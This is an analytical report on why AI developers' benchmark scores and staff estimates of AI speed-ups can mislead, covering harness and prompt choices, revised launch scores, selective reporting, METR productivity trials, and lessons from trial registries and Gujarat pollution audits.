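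Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site's own coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harness. When both models use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, still about 55 points above Sol. The adapter accounts for the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise.

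Before Astra's launch, OpenAI had argued that the standard harness understates its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the then-current harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model also lost its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in its own products.

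This argument is strong because a person who had to forget their plan after every move would also play badly, and their score would be a poor measure of how well they could learn a game. Any developer who pays for access to the model can turn on the two features, which were not designed specifically for these puzzles. The 99.9% is therefore the more relevant score for someone deciding whether to use Astra with those features.

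Someone choosing between Astra and a rival can't tell from their scores which model is better if one used a specially built harness and the other used the standard one. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that tailoring the harness to each model makes comparisons difficult and may reward developers for adjusting it until the score rises. Other companies' models can also benefit from a better harness. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the same games but finished all the levels with a harness built by the chip maker Nvidia.

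Using the same harness for every model isn't perfectly fair, because discarding the reasoning hurts models trained to rely on it more than it hurts others. ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that a future model with general intelligence should be able to cope with it. It now reports and labels both scores, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

### Favourable prompts

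Changing only the wording of an instruction can affect a score. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can find passages with similar meanings. Many of these models take a short instruction describing the task. A common set of benchmarks uses one instruction per task and lets developers supply their own.

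Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used language models to help write about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 datasets, and tested them on six embedding models. For most of the models, more than half of the published scores were above the median score from these instructions, whereas about half would have been if developers had picked their wording at random. But on several tasks, the BGE models' published scores were far below what an ordinary instruction would have given.

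Changing the wording of the instructions was enough to change the rankings. The largest BGE model rose from fifth of six to third when it used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first when it used its best instructions and its rivals used their worst. Ordinary developers can't choose their rivals' instructions because they don't control those entries, but someone writing up a private comparison could.

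This can happen in good faith, since a developer may simply report the instruction that worked best while building the model. Users who copy that instruction can expect roughly the published score, but those who write their own should expect a lower one. The study tested only small open-weight models in English, so the effect may differ in large commercial models.

### Scores that changed on launch day

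OpenAI published its announcement of Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon. For Fortune, Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed:

| Score | First archived copy | Later that day | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
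| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, so Astra's lead over the Anthropic model doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 before settling at 14.6. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. Other changes helped Anthropic, raising Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4% on a test of medical questions.

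OpenAI told Fortune that scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. It also said it had taken the page down for reasons unrelated to the scores. It was considering restoring Sol's score of 5.5% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, thought such late changes were normal, since the model, harness and grading are often still changing in the days before a launch.

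Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who worked on *Evaluation Cards*, were more suspicious. They told Fortune that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, which helps their marketing. They also found that OpenAI's technical document for Astra did not give the number of questions behind the hallucination rate. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is larger than chance would produce.

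ARC Prize's results may explain one of the changes. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is the adapter score at maximum effort. The published page gave 99.99%, close to the 99.9% at high effort. According to a note on the page, scores were the maximum at any effort, so OpenAI may simply have applied that rule more consistently. This raised the score by only about a point, but under the rule the reported score is always the highest of several, whether that result reflects better performance or luck.

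Readers can't tell from the archived copies which changes were corrections and which were choices. They could ask only because an internet archive happened to save the page several times that afternoon. Chen suggested that companies say what changed in a test whenever they revise a published score.

### Choosing which tests to report

Developers can also create a favourable impression by choosing which benchmarks to publish, even if every score is accurate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an example when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) wrote that DeepSeek's published results made V4 look about as capable as American models released two months before it. On CAISI's own tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before V4.

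CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the difference. Its results for V4 and for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that V4 appeared to match, show how much depends on the choice of tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 90% |
| Harder science problems (FrontierScience) | 72% | 74% |
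| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 92% | 97% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 79% | 74% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 60% | 44% |

Someone who reported only the first three rows could fairly call the models equal, but the last two rows show a large gap. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. But its figure of eight months also depends on its choice to weight five subjects equally, and an average that favoured mathematics and science would have made the lag shorter. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the challenges.

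DeepSeek's V4 may have done worse on PortBench because CAISI keeps that test private and no developer can have trained on its questions. V4 may also be weaker at long tasks that require an agent to act. It also trailed on the hacking test, which is public, so PortBench's secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

CAISI found a similar pattern in July 2026 when it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The company had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) confirmed the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, but found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI had tried to get the model's best performance, and for mathematics it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. Z.ai had published no results for hacking,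 security or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models it tested.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% each appeared in only one announcement. GPQA Diamond was one of the few in wide use. Developers who report a GPQA Diamond score know that outsiders will probably check it, which may be one reason Epoch AI found these scores so accurate. An unusual benchmark may suit a new model's purpose better than a popular one, but readers then have little to compare the score with.

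Averaging many tests doesn't solve the problem. *Position*, a paper on claims that a model is the best in its field, examined ten sets of benchmarks from public leaderboards. In more than half the comparisons between top models, the leader's advantage was too small to matter, did not hold across most tasks, or depended on a single dataset.

### How many reports include an outside test

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, chosen at random from 64 that a widely used software library links to. Only eight included any test by a third party. Two language models extracted this information separately and mostly agreed on whether a report included such a test. A program checked that their quotations were genuine, but no person has checked the results. The sample leaves out closed models and models for which the library links no report.

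A model announced without outside test results may still be tested later, because people can download open-weight models and run them after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. But most of the announcement's first readers have only the scores the developer reported.

In 22 of the 40 reports, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other publications, which may have used different settings. In eight, they reran the rival models under the same conditions as their own. Mistral did this in its report on Mistral 7B, which also mentioned an independent human evaluation.

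Outside measurements also need checking. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point. The 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 and the 10% that Epoch AI measured both came from versions of the test from before these corrections.

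## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work

A developer who says AI made last week's work twice as fast is guessing, because nobody saw how long the work would have taken without AI. Outsiders can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, but they can't check this estimate that way. AI companies use developers' guesses to judge how much AI is speeding up AI development.

### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

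*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' guesses about how AI affected their working speed with the results of an experiment. The researchers recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each.

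Programmers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though neither was required.

The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but the programmers' own forecasts suggested that these tasks also happened to be slightly harder. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

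log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not, and F is the forecast of the time needed without AI. The forecast accounts for the difficulty that the programmer foresaw, which leaves β as the effect of AI on the logarithm of the time. Converted to a percentage, e^β − 1, the effect was a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates and the measurement come to:

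| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the work | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The estimate the programmers made after the work matters most here, because by then they were assessing work they had done. Their earlier estimate was a prediction about tools that many of them hardly knew, since only 44% had used Cursor. By the time of the second estimate, each had completed about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and had written down how long each one took. Yet their average estimate had moved by only four percentage points.

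The researchers calculated the slowdown from the times the programmers wrote down. For the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the programmers' own times. So the programmers knew roughly how long their tasks had taken, but misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

One person could easily miss a 19% slowdown in 15 tasks of different sizes, but random mistakes should largely cancel out across 16 people, and these mistakes did not. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the average belief would still have been 22 points too favourable. The programmers were much better at judging which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

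### Repeating the trial with newer tools

The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025, used by experts on large projects they knew well, where Becker and colleagues thought AI would help least. A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026), which ran both trials, estimated that AI instead cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers (95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

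METR considered these figures unreliable because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were missing. More programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Some also ran agents in the background while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

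Most of these problems bias the estimates downwards, so the true speed-up was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for the missing tasks and programmers using assumptions that deliberately favoured high speed-ups, which raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

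A later experiment avoided both kinds of selection by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up over Opus 4.6. The pilot doesn't show how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI.

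None of this later work measured the gap between estimated and actual speed-up again. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that it knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared people's estimates with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. The figure of about 40 points therefore comes from 16 people using outdated tools. With better tools, developers could now be right that AI speeds them up but no better at estimating by how much.

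### Surveys of staff

AI companies mostly ask their employees how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, the median employee in a survey at Anthropic reported producing four times as much with AI, according to Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher. The next month, the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model put AI's effect on the overall pace of the company's progress "well short of" a doubling.

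The samples behind such figures have been small. The surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 covered fewer than 20 people each, and the one for Mythos polled 130 people on Slack. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and its reliance on estimates that people are known to make badly.

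METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI affected their speed and the value of what they produced. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or do work that AI helps less. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold replied, so the answers may not be typical.

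AI can speed up work by a different factor than it raises the work's value, even when developers estimate both accurately. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The work the engineer used to do in a day now takes 4.8 hours, a speedup of 1.7 times. But the engineer still spends four hours on code and now completes four changes. Without AI, this new day's work would have taken 24 hours, so by this measure the speedup is 3 times. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes, it has risen 2.2 times.

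The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic. Kwa starts from the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before and still do, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else:

| Increase in | Engineer in the example | Anthropic researcher |
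|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Value produced | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Speed on the present mix of tasks | 3.0 times | 4.5 times |

The lowest figure for Anthropic is close to the fourfold gain its staff reported. The staff may have estimated quite accurately how long their current work would have taken without AI, even though they would have skipped much of that work without it. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys interpret the question this way.

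Kwa estimates the real increase in researchers' output at about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from the 2025 trial, the increase falls to about 2 times. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

The company's progress also depends on computing power, so even a correct estimate of how much AI increases researchers' output would not show how much it speeds up that progress. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which, if computing power is unchanged, the overall speed of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, a 2.5-fold increase in output makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April. The staff's estimate of a fourfold increase, taken literally,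 would make progress 2.1 times as fast, which is incompatible with that statement.

### Claims about a whole company's progress

A claim about AI's effect on a whole company can be about how fast the company is progressing or about what causes the progress.

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which reported the interview, also linked self-improvement to a faster launch schedule.

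Kavukcuoglu was talking about causes, and AI can be a major cause of progress that isn't accelerating. If each gain on an index of model capability takes 30% more research effort than the last, and AI supplies the extra effort, the index will rise steadily, but without AI it would have slowed down. Models can also come out more often without capability rising any faster over the year.

"A major factor" is also too vague for later measurements to disprove, because it could describe a lab whose rate of progress had doubled or one whose rate had not changed.

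METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed the rate of progress separately from its causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

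In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was less informative because it was as consistent with a factor of 1.2 as with these figures.

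### Why the estimates go wrong

The store managers who misremembered their rankings had been told the correct ones, but programmers never learn how long a task would have taken by the other method. One participant in the 2025 trial noted wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, which a clock could record. Another noted that a task would have taken three more hours without AI, but that figure was a guess.

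People may also mistake saved effort for saved time. The screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, checking the results, waiting and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%. These activities may be less tiring than writing code, but they still add to the time a task takes.

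The evidence for this explanation is mixed. One programmer told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it besides speed, but the researchers did not measure effort and listed its role as unclear. If the programmers kept Cursor because it made their work easier, their choice was reasonable even though they were wrong about how much it sped them up.

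Optimism about AI can also lead developers to keep using it when it slows them down. The programmers were free to stop using it, but someone who believes a tool is saving time has no reason to stop.

### What a company would need to log

Ordinary business records rarely contain the data needed to check developers' estimates. According to The Decoder, many companies don't directly measure productivity in office work. Shore (2026) writes in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that software has no standard unit of output, since features and bugs vary in size. Comparing finished work with planned schedules doesn't help much either, because teams' schedules are nearly always too optimistic.

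Before anyone knows which tools the programmer will use, a company could record each task and a forecast of how long it would take with and without AI. It should then assign the tools at random. If staff refuse to work without AI, the company can randomly assign an older or a newer model, as in the Fable 5 pilot, but this measures only the difference between the two models.

The log of the work itself should include time spent on instructions, waiting, checking and repairs after review. For someone supervising several agents, it should record how long the person attended to each task, because adding up the agents' running times would count the same hour several times. It should also list the tasks that people held back or abandoned, and why. In the second trial, those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most.

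Measurements of time alone can't show whether the extra work was worth doing. METR recommends asking managers or productivity specialists about the value of employees' work, and defining the question carefully. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a third party should ideally question staff and managers and publish the results. A claim about a whole lab's progress would also require dated records of its computing power, staff numbers and model scores, so that others could check whether progress had sped up before debating the cause.

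## Evidence from medicine, science and pollution auditing that outside records help

Medical researchers, psychologists and pollution regulators were dealing with flattering self-reports long before AI companies began publishing benchmark scores. Some now require people to state their plans in advance, or use inspectors whom the inspected party doesn't pay. Researchers in all three fields have measured how results differ with and without these safeguards.

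### Heart trials before and after registration

A clinical trial may record many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. The primary outcome is the one used to judge whether the treatment worked. Researchers who choose it after seeing the data can pick whichever outcome came out best, much as a developer can publish the best of ten benchmark runs. A registry makes this harder by publishing the chosen primary outcome with a date. A 1997 law created the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov.

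Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and artery disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded all of them. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated every result in the same way:

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
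| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the two successful trials are among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000.

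Luck alone can produce many such successes. If a treatment does nothing, each outcome still has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit under the usual test. With k independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.975^k

which is 26% for 12 outcomes. Outcomes in the same trial tend to move together, so the real chance is lower, and some of the 12 trials may have found genuine smaller benefits.

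The comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so any other change around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out tougher comparison treatments as the cause, since about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo.

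The later trials also more often counted deaths or illnesses such as heart attacks, which are harder to prevent than changes in things like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery are to achieve. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, about 14 of the 30 earlier trials counted deaths or illnesses, compared with 21 of the 25 later ones. But among these trials, the number reporting a benefit still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the harder outcomes explain little of the drop.

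The timing is a more serious problem for the idea that registration was responsible. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, before the law creating the registry had passed. They registered before publishing, but they can't have registered before they began. Closer supervision by the institute, or the stricter reporting rules that journals were adopting at the time, may have contributed.

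Success rates can also fall after registration has become routine. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* found that 2 of 5 fertility trials in leading journals succeeded in 2010–2015, compared with 3 of 12 in 2021–2025. The share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83% between those periods. These are too few trials to establish a trend, but they show that trial size can change along with results.

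### Psychology papers accepted before the results

A journal can still refuse to publish a disappointing result from a study whose plan was registered. Psychologists therefore developed the registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before any results exist. Nosek and Lakens explain in *Registered Reports* that the researchers then report the planned analysis, disclose any departures from it and label further analyses as exploratory.

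Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose the registered report format themselves, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Many early registered reports were replications of published experiments, including all 15 that Nosek and Lakens introduced. Researchers may have picked those experiments because the original results looked doubtful.

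Replications could explain the whole gap only if they were very common and usually failed. Suppose registered reports on new hypotheses succeeded 96% of the time, like ordinary papers. Even if every replication failed, replications would have to make up 54% of the 71 papers to bring the average down to 44%. If a third of them succeeded, they would have to make up 83%.

There is also a reason to distrust the 96% that doesn't depend on the comparison. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that such high success rates don't fit the low statistical power of psychology experiments. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that is really there. If researchers published everything as planned, the expected share of positive results would be

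t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

where t is the share of hypotheses that are true and 0.05 is the usual rate of false alarms. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share could not exceed the power, so a 96% success rate would require almost perfect experiments. With half the hypotheses true and a power of 80%, the formula gives 42.5%. Other combinations would give a similar figure, so this doesn't prove that 44% is the right rate for psychology, but it is at least a plausible one.

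The format prevents authors from swapping hypotheses unnoticed and journals from rejecting a paper for its results. Because it makes both changes at once, the 52-point gap doesn't show which matters more.

### Outcomes switched after registration

Researchers can still report a different outcome from the one they registered, but a registry entry lets readers detect the change by comparing the report with the original plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. They counted an altered outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

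Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The researchers reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that forbids this.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. One journal said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and another suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

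The 87% overstates how often readers got the wrong answer about a treatment, because it includes trials that left out or added only a minor outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) did not report a planned primary outcome at all. Goldacre and colleagues also did not judge whether researchers had good reasons for the changes. An earlier review that they cite, which is more informative about motive, covered 27 studies of switching. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies checked how switching affected the results, and found that it favoured significant findings in half the trials.

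Some researchers register their trials too late for the registration to be much use as a record of the original plan. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in stomach and liver medicine published from 2017 to 2021. Fifty had no registration and another 63 had registered retrospectively, so 69% had a plan on file in time. Other researchers register promptly but never publish. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009), in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, noted that most registered cancer trials were still unpublished. A doctor who reads only journals won't know that these trials exist, but the registry at least lets someone count them.

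### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for outside checking comes from a randomised experiment. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing a client. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

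Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 factories carried on as before. The other 233, chosen at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the auditor's readings. In the second year, the researchers kept the average fee the same but paid more to auditors whose readings matched the rechecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

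Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of both. These are the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | According to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

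The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% did in the rechecks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' smoke readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass without looking unusual. Some of this continued under the new system, where 39% of their smoke readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

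Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central pool paid it. The change therefore did not require more honest people to enter auditing.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with the new audits (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut. The fall was mostly in water pollution. Air pollution hardly changed, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a rise that could be due to chance.

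The dirtiest factories appear to have cleaned up the most. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator responded to violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up over 70% of its actions against factories at more than ten times the pollution limit, compared with under 10% for factories just above the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

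The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because those factories had long records of violations. In both groups, around 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a typical year. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding.

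### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

All 233 factories got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the rechecks. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately.

The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year late. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it was not randomly assigned, so another change at the start of that year could have caused the rise.

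The parts may also depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee with no risk of a recheck can still invent the readings and keep the money, or hand some of it back to the factory. Rechecks are less effective when factories can choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And an auditor who is assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still can't afford to take the measurements. A regulator who adopts only one of the four parts therefore can't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

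### What the successful records had in common

In the later heart trials, the registered reports and the reformed audits, someone had decided how to judge the results before they came in. The trials had a declared primary outcome, the psychologists had an accepted plan, and the factories had a legal limit for each pollutant. This makes it hard to relabel a failure as a success, as long as someone compares the results with the plan. In the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, the plans existed but journals had not enforced them.

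In each field, someone also had a list of cases that the people being judged couldn't quietly shorten. A registry shows trials that never reached a journal, and a journal that has accepted a registered report expects to publish it. The Gujarat regulator had no definitive list of the factories that had to submit an audit, so the researchers made their own, and their final survey included factories that had submitted no report. Ordinary psychology journals have no such list, so a reader can't tell how many failed experiments were left out of the 96% figure.

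The best evidence is for making the checker's income independent of the findings, though Gujarat tested this only as part of a package of reforms. Factories there had already used outside auditors for over a decade, and those auditors could lose their licence for false reports. They became much more accurate when they no longer risked losing a client over an unfavourable report. The same conflict of interest can arise when an AI company pays for an evaluation of its own model. Reviewers of a registered report are in a similar position to the reformed auditors, since they give their verdict before anyone knows whether the results will support the hypothesis. The heart trials fit this pattern less well, because at least 23 of the 25 later ones had some industry money or free drugs, and nearly all of those still reported no benefit.

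Gujarat extended random auditor assignment, fixed fees and rechecks to the whole state in 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Software now picks the auditor, so the regulator's staff have no say in the choice either.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national audit rules that copy only some of this. The rules require random assignment, but also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's duties. They forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit, but leave the method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) quotes Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former head of Bihar state's pollution board, who warned that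 the authorities will still have to act on what auditors report. India's pollution boards often depend on other agencies to close a factory or collect compensation, and in Gujarat the factories that cleaned up were mainly those at risk of closure.

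## How to keep a reliable record of AI forecasts and tests

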